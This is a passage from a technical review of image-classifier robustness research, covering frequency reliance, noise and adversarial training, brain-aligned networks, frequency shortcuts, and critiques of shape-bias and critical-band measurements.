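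Noise training raised accuracy by almost 25 points under Gaussian noise but lowered it by about 10 points in fog. Yin and colleagues argue that a network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail and depend more on coarse patterns, which fog disturbs. The filter results support this account, since the low-pass filter also raised accuracy under blur and lowered it in fog, and the high-pass filter did the reverse.

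The ImageNet comparison does not include adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy from 57% to 80% under glass blur, but lowered it from 90% to 73% in fog and from 96% to 87% on undistorted images.

In a second test, Yin and colleagues measured sensitivity to each frequency separately. They added a single wave pattern to every ImageNet validation photograph, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for many patterns. The ordinary ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training made it less sensitive to high frequencies and more sensitive to the lowest ones. A strong enough pattern could push accuracy below 10% even though people could still recognise the objects.

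The frequency account predicts which corruptions get easier or harder, but not by how much. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over the spectrum, and the low-pass filter keeps 45 × 45 of the 224 × 224 entries, so the filter removes about 96% of the noise. The network that received the filtered images classified 49.0% of the noisy images correctly, while the noise-trained network, which received all of the noise, classified 69.6% correctly. Ignoring high frequencies can therefore explain only part of the benefit of noise training. The rest probably comes from learning to handle noise in the frequencies that the network still uses.

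The average over the 12 corruptions is also misleading, because three of them are kinds of noise. On the other nine, noise training barely changed average accuracy (53.7%, compared with 53.5% for ordinary training), because the shift towards low frequencies made the network better at some corruptions and worse at others.

Yin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added low-frequency noise whose average spectrum matched that of fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Robustness to fog therefore depends on more than frequency, since fog has a spatial structure that its average spectrum does not capture. Yin and colleagues also suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because most of the energy in natural images is at low frequencies.

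AutoAugment shows that the trade-off is avoidable. It improved accuracy on 11 of the 12 ImageNet corruptions, including noise, fog and low contrast, and reduced it only on zoom blur. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where adding wave patterns to AugMix training greatly reduced sensitivity to perturbations at all frequencies. Neither method works by making the network favour low or high frequencies.

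### The case for low-frequency reliance

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) make a stronger claim for low frequencies in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*. They started with networks trained to resemble animal brains. One, a ResNet-18, learned to classify small grey pictures while also matching the similarities between pictures measured in recordings from mouse V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. This raised the average adversarial change needed to fool it from 1.34/255 to 3.09/255 of the brightness range. A VGG-19 that also learned to predict the responses of monkey V1 improved less, from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255.

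To find out which frequencies these networks preferred, Li and colleagues made hybrid images. Each combines the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another picture from a different class. If M is a mask that keeps frequencies up to a mixing frequency f_mix, the spectrum of the hybrid is

F(hybrid) = M ∘ F(first picture) + (1 − M) ∘ F(second picture).

As f_mix rises, the hybrid contains more of the first picture, which supplies the low frequencies, and the network becomes more likely to name that picture's class. The reversal frequency is the f_mix at which the network is equally likely to name either picture's class. A lower reversal frequency means that the network names the low-frequency picture's class even when this picture contributes only a narrow range of frequencies. Unlike the filter-based scores for low- and high-frequency reliance, this test puts the two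 ranges in conflict, as cue-conflict images do with shape and texture.

Training on mouse data lowered the reversal frequency from 0.53 to 0.37 of the highest frequency in the image, and training on monkey data lowered it from 0.43 to 0.38. Li and colleagues then tested publicly available CIFAR-10 models that other groups had made robust by adversarial training or augmentation. All had lower reversal frequencies than ordinary models and did better on corrupted images.

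These comparisons are correlational, so Li and colleagues also imposed the preference directly by placing a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18 before training it. On CIFAR-10, this made the network about as robust to corruptions and attacks as several more elaborate methods did. Robustness to corruption was highest at an intermediate blur.

The results on ImageNet were less clear. Six models trained for robustness to corruption had lower reversal frequencies than the baseline and did better on ImageNet-C. Two adversarially trained models also had lower reversal frequencies but did worse than the baseline, probably because their ordinary accuracy was low. Blurred models again did best at an intermediate setting, but the other models followed the blurred models' curve less closely than on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues suggest that some of the features that make a network robust on larger images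 may not be low-frequency.

The difference between the mouse and monkey results supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues estimate from earlier recordings that, at the image sizes used, neurons in mouse V1 prefer about 2.7 cycles per image and those in monkey V1 about 16.3. This fits the larger shift towards low frequencies in the network trained on mouse data. Training on monkey data caused only a small shift but still improved robustness, perhaps because the data convey other useful features. The two experiments also used different networks, pictures and training methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of species.

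It is also unclear whether a network's frequency preferences are a cause or a result of its robustness. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* compared the preferred frequencies of individual network units with those of neurons in macaque V1. The match was closer in robust networks than in others. Training for robustness may therefore change a network's frequency preferences, even if those preferences do little to make it robust.

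### The human channel in brain-aligned networks

To test this possibility, Shao and colleagues first looked for a correlation between the frequencies a network relies on and its adversarial robustness. They then trained networks to rely on the frequencies they had identified.

The first step used networks from the same team's earlier work, trained both to classify images and to match human brain recordings. Each network was matched to one of seven regions along the ventral stream, the visual pathway that people use to recognise objects. Networks matched to later regions were more robust than those matched to earlier ones. The comparison also included a baseline and three controls trained to match random signals or brain responses to the wrong images.

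To measure frequency reliance, Shao and colleagues attacked each network and calculated the spectrum of the successful changes to the images. An attack can change an image only by a limited amount, so it should concentrate on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. They divided the spectrum into six bands and measured each band's share of the total energy. They then correlated the change in this share from the baseline network with the gain in robustness across the other ten networks.

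| Band (cycles per image) | Spearman correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The share of energy in the human channel, the band in which noise disrupts human recognition, predicts robustness almost perfectly. But the shares of all bands add up to 100%, so more energy in one band means less in others. The positive correlation for the human channel and the negative one for the highest frequencies may therefore partly reflect the same change. The correlation for the human channel alone doesn't show that networks become robust by using the same frequencies as people.

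In the second step, Shao and colleagues trained new ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet classes and changed only the images. The Fourier transform describes each wave pattern by its amplitude, which is its strength, and its phase, which is the position of its light and dark stripes. Edges and shapes appear where the stripes of many patterns line up. Scrambling the phase moves the stripes to random positions, which destroys the shapes but keeps the same amount of energy at every frequency. The new phase φ′ of each pattern is the angle of

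M e^{iφ} + (1 − M) e^{iφ_r},

where φ is the original phase, φ_r a random phase and M a mask between 0 and 1. Where M is 1, the phase stays the same, and where M is 0, it becomes random.

Shao and colleagues tried to steer networks towards the human channel by keeping the phase in that band and scrambling it at other frequencies. They did this to 30% of the training images for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one. They trained other networks with images whose phase was intact only below 3.5 cycles, or only in a wider low-frequency range that included part of the human channel. Each condition had five networks with different random starting weights, all tested on unscrambled images. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength, using seven strengths from 1/255 to 7/255.

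| Phase left intact in the altered images | Adversarial robustness compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Human channel only | lower, and lowest with the strong bias |
| Below 3.5 cycles only | similar or slightly higher |
| Wider low-frequency range, with part of the human channel | similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some images, below 3.5 cycles in others | lower |
| Everything except the human channel | lower |
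| Everything except below 3.5 cycles | lower still |

Training networks towards the human channel made them less robust than the baseline. If the human channel made networks robust, this training should have given the best result, followed by training towards the wider low-frequency range. Shao and colleagues checked the spectra of the attacks again and confirmed that the networks relied more on the intended band, so the training had changed them as planned.

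The brain-aligned networks relied more on both the human channel and the lowest frequencies, so robustness might have needed the two together. The combined condition gave a spectrum more like that of the brain-aligned networks, but robustness still fell. In the last two rows, scrambling the human channel did some harm, but less than scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles, so the channel is not especially important for robustness.

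The small benefit of low-frequency training does not explain the effect of brain alignment either. Shao and colleagues trained two further sets of low-frequency networks with nearly the same procedure as the brain-aligned ones. Their shifts towards low frequencies were about two and up to four times as large as those of the brain-aligned networks. The first set was no more robust than any of the seven brain-aligned networks, and the second was only as robust as one whose shift was minimal. If low-frequency reliance were the main cause, the larger shifts should have produced larger gains in robustness.

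A common cause would explain both findings. Learning to match the brain may change how a network represents objects, which could increase both its robustness and its use of the human channel. Robustness and use of the channel would then be correlated across brain-aligned networks, but increasing use of the channel by other means would not increase robustness. Consistent with this, the frequency-trained networks' representations were hardly more similar to human brain activity than the baseline's. Shao and colleagues suggest that robustness may depend on how clearly a network separates the representations of different objects, whichever frequencies it uses.

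The experiment measured only adversarial robustness, so human-channel training might still help with noise, fog or sketches. It used one small architecture and 50 classes. It also relied mainly on one way of inducing the bias, which exposes networks to strange images and might do harm for reasons unrelated to the target band. When Shao and colleagues used ordinary filters instead, the shifts in reliance were less precise and no condition improved robustness. The robustness score also includes ordinary mistakes, so a training method that lowers accuracy on unaltered images would lower the score.

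The reliance measure is also hard to interpret, because a band receives a large share of an attack's energy if small changes in it easily mislead the network. Training that increases this share may make the network more vulnerable in that band rather than teach it to use the band as people do. Narrowing the critical band, as Subramanian and colleagues proposed, means reducing sensitivity to noise outside the human channel. Scrambling makes the network relatively more sensitive within the channel, but the experiment did not include the noise test needed to show whether the band narrowed.

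The description of the human-channel mask is also ambiguous. Its formula gives the centre as 4.5 on a scale of log₂ f, with f in cycles per image, which literally means 2^4.5, or about 23 cycles, below the human channel. Subramanian and colleagues, who supplied the value 4.5, counted octaves from 1.75 cycles, which puts the centre at 39.6. Shao and colleagues report increased reliance in the target range, which suggests that they used the correct centre and that only the notation is wrong.

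### Blurring the input of a finished network

Blurring a network's input changes which frequencies it uses without retraining. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, the study that raised a ResNet-101's shape bias this way, also measured how closely blurred models match human errors. The idea for the blur came from Imagen, an image generator that can also work as a classifier and has a shape bias of 0.99. Imagen shrinks each image to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail and might explain why it resembles people. Earlier work had suggested that the resemblance came from learning to generate images or from the noise in Imagen's training.

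The study tested whether shrinking was enough by applying it to a large OpenCLIP model that does not generate images. It also tried a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. The next table gives the results on the 17 test sets that Geirhos and colleagues used to compare models with people. Error consistency measures how much a model and a person fail on the same pictures, beyond chance.

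| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 72 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 71 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.60 | 0.28 | 78 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 75 |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 0.96 | 0.37 | 72 |

Blurring images raised OpenCLIP's shape bias to the human level and made its errors more human-like than Imagen's, but lowered its accuracy by 6 percentage points. With stronger blur, error consistency began to fall. Almost all the other models tested, including convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet, showed the same pattern.

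A network can therefore reach a human-level shape bias score without retraining, and so without learning anything new about shape. Part of the increase may come from fewer texture answers rather than more correct shape answers, because the score excludes responses that match neither the shape nor the texture class.

Since accuracy fell, even a human-like shape bias is not enough to improve generalisation. The result doesn't show that shape bias is harmful, because blur also removes information that the model could have used.

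The loss of accuracy is partly unavoidable for a model that starts out more accurate than people. A model that classified every picture correctly would have an error consistency of 0 with any person who made mistakes, since it would share none of them. The highest possible error consistency with the human participants is 0.674, according to the study's calculations, and reaching it requires an accuracy of 67%. Many of the errors that blurring adds must fall on pictures that people also find difficult, because random errors would not raise the agreement above chance.

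The proposed explanation for this agreement is that blurring gives the network roughly the same information the participants had. Each picture appeared for only 200 milliseconds, and at such short exposures people are much less sensitive to fine patterns than to coarse ones. The best blur closely matched a published curve of human sensitivity for that duration. A filter shaped like the curve itself produced an error consistency of 0.365. An algorithm that searched for the best filter also found a low-pass filter, although the search used the same images as the final test.

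The best blur fits poorly with the idea that people recognise objects mainly through the human channel. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the amplitude of a pattern with f cycles per image by

exp(−2π²σ²f²/224²).

Gaussian blur with σ = 2.5 leaves about 15% of the amplitude at 28 cycles, the lower edge of the channel, and about 2% at its centre. So OpenCLIP made the most human-like errors when its images had lost most of the detail in that channel. The difference in viewing time may explain this, since participants in the critical-band test could look at each picture for as long as they liked. If so, the frequencies people use depend on the viewing conditions, and a network with one fixed preference can't match people under all of those conditions.

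Accuracy on blurred images is different from a human-like shape bias, and it does seem to require training. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, a network trained only on sharp images did very poorly on heavily blurred ones, although people did well without practice. Starting with blurred images and gradually making them sharper did not help. Only a network that saw blurred images throughout training reached the human level, exceeding it by about 10%. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* likewise found that training on both blurred and sharp images let a network recognise objects over a broader range of frequencies. This kind of training adds to the information a network can use, whereas blurring images at test time removes information.

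### Frequency shortcuts

Relying on a few frequencies can also help or hurt, depending on the test. A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that a network can use on its own to assign images to a class, usually because those frequencies carry a simple feature such as a texture. Wang and colleagues developed a search method for finding these shortcuts in networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

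An earlier method removed one frequency at a time and measured how much the network's error increased. It would have needed about 8,500 hours for ImageNet, and it could miss frequencies that matter only in combination. The new method takes about 220 hours and works from coarse to fine:

1. It divides the spectrum into large square patches and makes many random selections, each containing 60% of them.
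2. For each selection, it removes all other frequencies from a sample of training images and measures the network's error on each class.
3. It keeps the selections with the lowest error for each class, divides them into smaller patches, and again samples 60%.
4. After six rounds, the best remaining selection becomes the class's dominant frequency map.

Six rounds leave about 0.6⁶, or 5%, of the spectrum. Wang and colleagues then test the network on images that contain only the remaining frequencies. If it still recognises more than a chosen share of the images in a class, they count that class as having a shortcut. Raising this threshold identifies stronger shortcuts. Across ten classes, the new method found strong shortcuts for six and the earlier one for two.

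Wang and colleagues applied the search to ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two transformers and found shortcuts in all four. They then compared classes with and without shortcuts on several test sets.

| Test images | Accuracy on classes with shortcuts, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 | generally higher |
| ImageNet-C | generally higher |
| Single-step adversarial attack | higher, especially for strong shortcuts |
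| ImageNet-Sketch | about the same |
| ImageNet-R | lower |

Their explanation is that most shortcuts correspond to textures. New and corrupted photographs and adversarial images largely keep an object's texture, so the shortcut still works. A cartoon or sketch replaces the texture, so the shortcut no longer indicates the class. In one example, a network recognised a dugong in a photograph with 99.9% confidence. It still recognised the dugong at reduced contrast and after an adversarial attack on the image, but not in a sketch.

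The higher accuracy on photographs is weak evidence that shortcuts help, because the comparison is between different classes. A class with a distinctive texture may be easier to recognise, and it would also be more likely to have a shortcut. The result on ImageNet-R is harder to explain this way. Among its 200 classes, those with shortcuts were easier than the others to recognise in ordinary photographs but harder in renditions. This reversal would be expected if the network depended on texture for those classes.

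The definition of a shortcut is also weak because it considers only how many images of a class the network still recognises after filtering. If a filter made every picture look like wire mesh, the network would classify all pictures of window screens correctly, but it would also call every dog a window screen. "Window screen" is the strongest shortcut class that Wang and colleagues found. ResNet-18 recognised 66% of its unfiltered images and 94% of the filtered ones. Counting how often the network assigns filtered images of other classes to this class would show whether the frequencies distinguish it from other classes.

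A network that uses frequency shortcuts can still learn other features. CCT, a compact transformer, had the most shortcuts of the four networks. It was about as accurate as ResNet-50 on ordinary images (80.6% against 80.1%) but much more accurate on ImageNet-C (57.7% against 48.9%). Wang and colleagues suggest that frequency shortcuts help if a network also learns other features of the object. But the two networks differ in architecture, so the shortcuts may not have contributed to CCT's higher accuracy on ImageNet-C.

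These findings help to interpret the positive correlation between high-frequency reliance and accuracy in the 48 ResNet-50 models. Fine detail contains information about the class. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on high-pass images, accuracy reached about 50%, compared with roughly 1% for the original ResNet-50, which had no such training. Using more of this information could well improve accuracy on new or corrupted photographs, as long as the shift leaves the detail intact.

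The shortcut results give no reason to expect the same benefit on renditions, where familiar textures are missing. But the ResNet-50 models that relied more on high frequencies tended to do better on renditions and sketches, perhaps only because they were trained on heavily altered images. They may also use fine edges that survive in a drawing. This is possible because relying on high frequencies is not the same as having many shortcuts, which can also include low frequencies. An experiment could separate these explanations by training networks with the same augmentation, scrambling the phase of the high frequencies for only some of them, and testing them all on renditions.

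## Whether the measurements are sound

If a bias score correlates only weakly with accuracy under distribution shift, the bias may matter little for generalisation, or the score may measure it badly. A score can also seem more useful than it is if it is computed from images similar to those on which it is meant to predict accuracy.

### Cue-conflict images as people see them

A cue-conflict image can reveal a preference only if the observer can recognise both cues. Kim and colleagues argue that style transfer often fails to ensure this. Style transfer separates shape from texture using a trained network's responses, which may not match what people see, and it does not control how strong each cue is in the finished image. In one example, elephant-skin texture makes a keyboard unrecognisable. Some of the pictures used as textures, such as rows of bottles, also contain shapes.

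To test how well the conflict images separate shape from texture, Kim and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on each class in those images with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. Classes whose shapes were easy to recognise in the conflict images tended to be easy as edge drawings, but not as silhouettes. The conflict images therefore seem to convey local contours better than overall form. Accuracy on the textures also correlated with accuracy on the pure shapes, which suggests that the textures contained some shape information.

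Twenty-two people were asked to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. Another 66 people classified images from REFINED-BIAS, a new dataset designed to replace the cue-conflict images.

| Images | Cue | Correct answers (%) | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | shape | 78 | 0.73 |
| Cue conflict | texture | 42 | 0.29 |
| REFINED-BIAS | shape | 99 | 0.98 |
| REFINED-BIAS | texture | 87 | 0.80 |

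Fleiss' kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance. It has the same form as error consistency, (o − e)/(1 − e), but o is the share of rater pairs that give an image the same label. The value of 0.29 means people often disagreed about what a texture was.

This complicates the human shape bias of 0.96, because people cannot answer with a texture they don't recognise. But that explains only part of the score. If a person recognised the two cues independently, at the rates in the table, and chose at random when they recognised both, their shape bias would be about 0.7. People therefore seem to prefer shape, though less strongly than 0.96 suggests.

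Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise two further objections. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture class occupies more of the image. In the original experiment, people answered by clicking on icons that showed each class as a silhouette, which may have prompted them to look for shapes. Both would exaggerate the difference between networks and people, the first by lowering the networks' shape bias and the second by raising people's. The networks' preference for texture was indeed weaker in the conflict images that confined the texture to an object's outline.

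### What the ratio and the label set hide

Shape bias is a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same score, 0.8, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score can rise while a model gets worse at recognising shapes, as long as its texture recognition falls by a larger proportion.

Kim and colleagues found a case of this when they progressively reduced the numerical precision of ResNet weights from 32 bits to 2. Shape bias on the cue-conflict images increased, although ordinary accuracy fell. On the REFINED-BIAS images, the networks became worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

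The cue-conflict test's restriction to 16 categories is another source of error. Suppose a network ranks rabbit first and cat second for an image. Rabbit is not one of the 16 categories, so the usual scoring ignores it and records the answer as cat. If the image has the shape of a cat, this counts as a shape answer even though the network ranked rabbit higher.

The usual test of shape bias restricts the labels a network can give. Across the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested, the average share of correct shape answers was 20% with the restricted labels and 4% with all 1,000 classes. For texture, the shares were 30% and 21%. Most shape answers in the usual test are therefore not the networks' highest-scoring class among all 1,000.

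The restriction also affects some models more than others. With all the labels, shape bias falls from 0.22 to 0.18 for an ordinary ResNet-50 but rises from 0.74 to 0.90 for a strongly adversarially trained one. Comparing networks with people requires the shorter list, but using it to compare networks with each other needlessly distorts the results.

### Separate scores for shape and texture

REFINED-BIAS contains 6,000 images from 20 groups of ImageNet classes. Ten groups, such as hourglasses and iPods, have distinctive shapes, and ten, such as strawberries and cheetahs, have distinctive textures. For the shape images, Kim and colleagues isolate the object, blur its interior and draw the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, they cut patches from inside the object and rearrange them. Each image contains only one cue, so shape and texture don't conflict.

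The score uses the rank r_i that the network gives to the correct class of image i, among all its classes:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i.

If the correct class ranks first, second and tenth for three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10)/3 = 0.53. Kim and colleagues calculate sensitivity separately for shape and texture, then define shape preference as shape sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities.

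The separate scores for shape and texture sensitivity are sensible in the extreme case of BagNet-9, which uses only tiny patches and scores 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. The network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 has a cue-conflict shape bias of 0.69 in the 48-model comparison, far above the baseline's, but its shape sensitivity is lower than the baseline's (0.43 against 0.56), as is its texture sensitivity. This fits the earlier finding that an adversarially trained ResNet-34 was no better than its baseline at recognising silhouettes, despite its high shape bias.

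Across 32 ResNet-50 models, ordinary accuracy rose with both sensitivities. Shape preference also correlated positively with ordinary accuracy, whether the models differed in training or in architecture. The sign of this correlation had depended on whether training or architecture varied when shape preference was measured with the cue-conflict score. Kim and colleagues conclude that shape preference contributes more to accuracy than texture preference does, and that good models use both cues.

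They did not test accuracy under distribution shift. However, their 20 models without adversarial training are also among the 48 ResNet-50 models, judging by the models' names and ordinary accuracies. Combining the published tables gives these Spearman correlations. The "adjusted" columns are partial correlations that control for ImageNet validation accuracy.

| Test | Shape bias | Shape bias, adjusted | Shape sensitivity | Shape sensitivity, adjusted |
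|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Before adjustment, shape sensitivity is by far the better predictor on all three tests. Much of this advantage comes from its correlation with ordinary accuracy, which is 0.78, compared with −0.61 for shape bias. After adjustment, shape sensitivity predicts better only on sketches, and shape bias predicts much better on corruptions. The choice of score therefore partly explains the weak unadjusted correlations of shape bias.

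The figures are approximate. Kim and colleagues give two different values for one model, recipe A3, and switching between them changes some of the correlations by about 0.05. The correlation on sketches may be high simply because white contours on black look like sketches.

The new measure takes its shape and texture images from different classes, so a difference between the two sensitivities may partly reflect how hard the classes are. The results also depend on choosing classes with one distinctive cue. On less distinctive classes, adversarial training had a significant effect, but none of the four kinds of training expected to increase shape preference did.

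Kim and colleagues validate the measure mainly by checking that it agrees with expectations, including the expectation that adversarial training should not change the preference. This makes the validation partly circular, because how adversarial training affects a network's use of shape is one of the questions in dispute.

### Preference under conflict and reliance on ordinary images

Even a perfect cue-conflict test would measure which cue determines a model's final answer, and this can change while the visual features the model has learned stay the same. The clearest evidence comes from vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model to answer questions about pictures.

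*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models on the cue-conflict images with neutral prompts and with prompts that asked for the shape or the texture. To find prompts with stronger effects, a language model repeatedly proposed new ones and received their scores. Prompts alone could lower shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72%, with little change in how often the model named either the shape or texture class. The search used the same images as the test, so the range might be narrower on new ones.

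Prompts had less effect on hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another. LLaVA-NeXT 7B chose the low-frequency picture's class 52.4% of the time with a neutral prompt, and between 48.7% and 54.5% of the time with the prompts from the search.

The weights and images were the same throughout, so the encoder's output must have contained information about both shape and texture. An ImageNet classifier takes no instructions, but its last layer also reduces many features to one answer. People can adjust to instructions too, but only partly. Gavrikov and colleagues note that the participants whom Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70%. Difficulty recognising the textures may have kept the bias from falling further.

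Two networks can have the same preference between cues but differ in reliance, which is how much a model needs a cue to classify ordinary images correctly. Suppose each network chooses the class with the highest score, and the strongest class that matches neither cue scores 4. In network A, an object's shape adds 5 to the score of its class and its texture adds 6. In network B, shape adds 3 and texture adds 5. Both networks choose the texture class when the cues conflict, so both have a shape bias of 0. But if the texture is missing, A still classifies the object correctly and B does not.

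Classifying a sketch depends on whether the network can recognise the object from shape alone, which shape bias does not measure. This may help explain why shape bias barely correlates with accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, while shape sensitivity correlates strongly.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much models rely on a cue by suppressing it in ordinary photographs and recording how much accuracy remained. They chose 800 photographs from the 16 usual categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, disrupted local shape as well. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges.

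Twenty people classified the same images after seeing each for 200 milliseconds. They chose their answers from a list of class names instead of from a set of silhouettes. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
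| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Disrupting local shape reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy far more than reducing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. A modern training recipe removed much of this reliance, although they caution that some recipes include augmentations similar to shuffling.

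The comparison assumes that the two changes damage the image equally, but the study's own measurements suggest that shuffling does more damage. On a scale where 1 is the original photograph, a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left a texture score of 0.52, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left a shape score of only 0.18. Shuffling also joins unrelated pieces of the picture, which creates false edges between them. The network may therefore have lost more accuracy on the shuffled images because they were more badly damaged, even if it did not depend more on shape than on texture.

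Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They describe each image by hand-designed features that record patterns at several scales in 21 overlapping regions. They then find a space of at most 15 dimensions in which the 16 categories of undamaged photographs are well separated, and place the altered photographs in the same space. If z_i is the position of image i, μ_k the average position of the n_k images in category k, and μ the average of all images, the separation is

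J = Σ_k n_k ‖μ_k − μ‖² / Σ_k Σ_{i in k} ‖z_i − μ_k‖².

The numerator measures how far apart the categories are, and the denominator how widely the images spread within each category. A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is the proportion of this separation that an alteration removes:

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original.

If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the SDI is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of each alteration and compared networks' accuracy at similar SDI values. They used Gaussian blur to reduce texture, and replaced shuffling with a grid distortion that bends the image without cutting it up. At similar SDI, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. Jiang and colleagues therefore conclude that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

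The different conclusion probably has another cause besides matching the damage, and the new alterations may account for much of it. Before any matching, at one representative strength of each alteration, four of the five networks already did worse under blur than under distortion. ResNet-50, for instance, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. EfficientNet showed the opposite pattern.

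Gaussian blur also affects shape, because it softens contours as well as surfaces. Burgert and colleagues measured a shape score of 0.66 after Gaussian blur, compared with 0.80 after the bilateral filter. Some of the accuracy lost under blur may therefore reflect the loss of sharp local contours, which they would count as shape.

Equal SDI also does not guarantee equal damage to the information that a network could use. The index depends on the hand-designed features, and Jiang and colleagues calculate the separation of the original photographs in a space constructed from those same photographs. That probably makes the originals look unusually well separated, so even a harmless alteration could raise the index. Other measures of separability gave broadly similar results, and they limit their conclusion to the alterations, models and features they tested.

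The two studies do not settle which cue convolutional networks rely on most. In both, accuracy falls when either cue is damaged, so the networks use shape as well as texture. Detail a few dozen pixels wide could be called "local shape" or "texture", and the choice is partly a matter of definition.

### Coarse and failed fits to the critical band

The original critical-band test used only about 30 images per condition, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. A network whose true accuracy is 60% would fall below the 50% threshold about one time in ten. Such errors can move a band's threshold and change the fitted curve.

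Random error in a score weakens its correlations. Let R_x and R_y be the reliabilities of two measurements, meaning the shares of their variance that reflect real differences between models. If the errors are independent, the expected correlation is

r_observed = r_true √(R_x R_y).

A true correlation of −0.6 would shrink to about −0.41 if the reliabilities were 0.5 for bandwidth and 0.95 for accuracy. The true correlation can therefore be stronger than the modest one observed, but we can't tell how much stronger without an estimate of reliability.

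Gavrikov and Keuper used 50,000 images in every condition, which reduced the standard error to about 0.2 percentage points. Their measurements are still coarse, and the 48 models share only 20 different fitted curves.

Before normalisation, 27 of the 48 models, including the original ResNet-50, have the same impossible bandwidth of 11,295 octaves and a centre at 3,682 cycles per image. This happens when even the weakest noise lowers accuracy below 50% in every band, which makes all seven thresholds equal. A bell-shaped curve can fit equal thresholds only if it is extremely wide, and its centre is then meaningless.

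Normalisation removes these failures but leaves some implausible fits. Models adversarially trained with ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4 and 8 have fitted bandwidths of 7.92, 10.46 and 7.47 octaves. All three exceed the seven octaves tested, and the second fit is centred at 114.5 cycles per image, beyond the finest horizontal detail in the images. A change in a single threshold may be enough to make the bandwidth jump this much.

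Because peak noise sensitivity clusters at 1.00, a weak linear relation with it could easily disappear, but a strong one would still be visible. If a normally distributed property were recorded only as "at 1.00" for 34 models and "below 1.00" for 14, its correlations would shrink by about a quarter.

The near-zero correlation between bandwidth and corruption accuracy in the 23 models with neither adversarial training nor a modern recipe is also hard to interpret. Seventeen of these models have a bandwidth of either 4.74 or 5.67 octaves. Because the test barely distinguishes these models, the correlation provides little evidence for or against an effect of bandwidth within this group.

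### When the predictor and the outcome overlap

The critical-band test overlaps with the 17 test sets of altered pictures, and in the ResNet-50 comparison it also overlaps with ImageNet-C, because part of ImageNet-C consists of noisy photographs too. The measure of low-frequency reliance has a similar problem, because low-pass filtering blurs images and ImageNet-C contains several kinds of blur.

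Overlap is unlikely to fully explain bandwidth's correlation with the robustness group. Across the 48 models, bandwidth correlated almost as strongly with accuracy on ordinary photographs, which have no added noise, as it did with that group.

In the comparison of more than 1,200 models, Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues correlated shape bias with average accuracy on 17 test sets, one of which consists of the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias. The shape class presumably counts as correct on that set, so shape answers raise both shape bias and average accuracy. If accuracies on the 17 sets were independent and equally variable, each would correlate with the average at 1/√17, or 0.24, just because the average includes it. The reported correlation between shape bias and average accuracy was only 0.13, so the overlap could account for all of it. Excluding the cue-conflict set would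 be an easy check.

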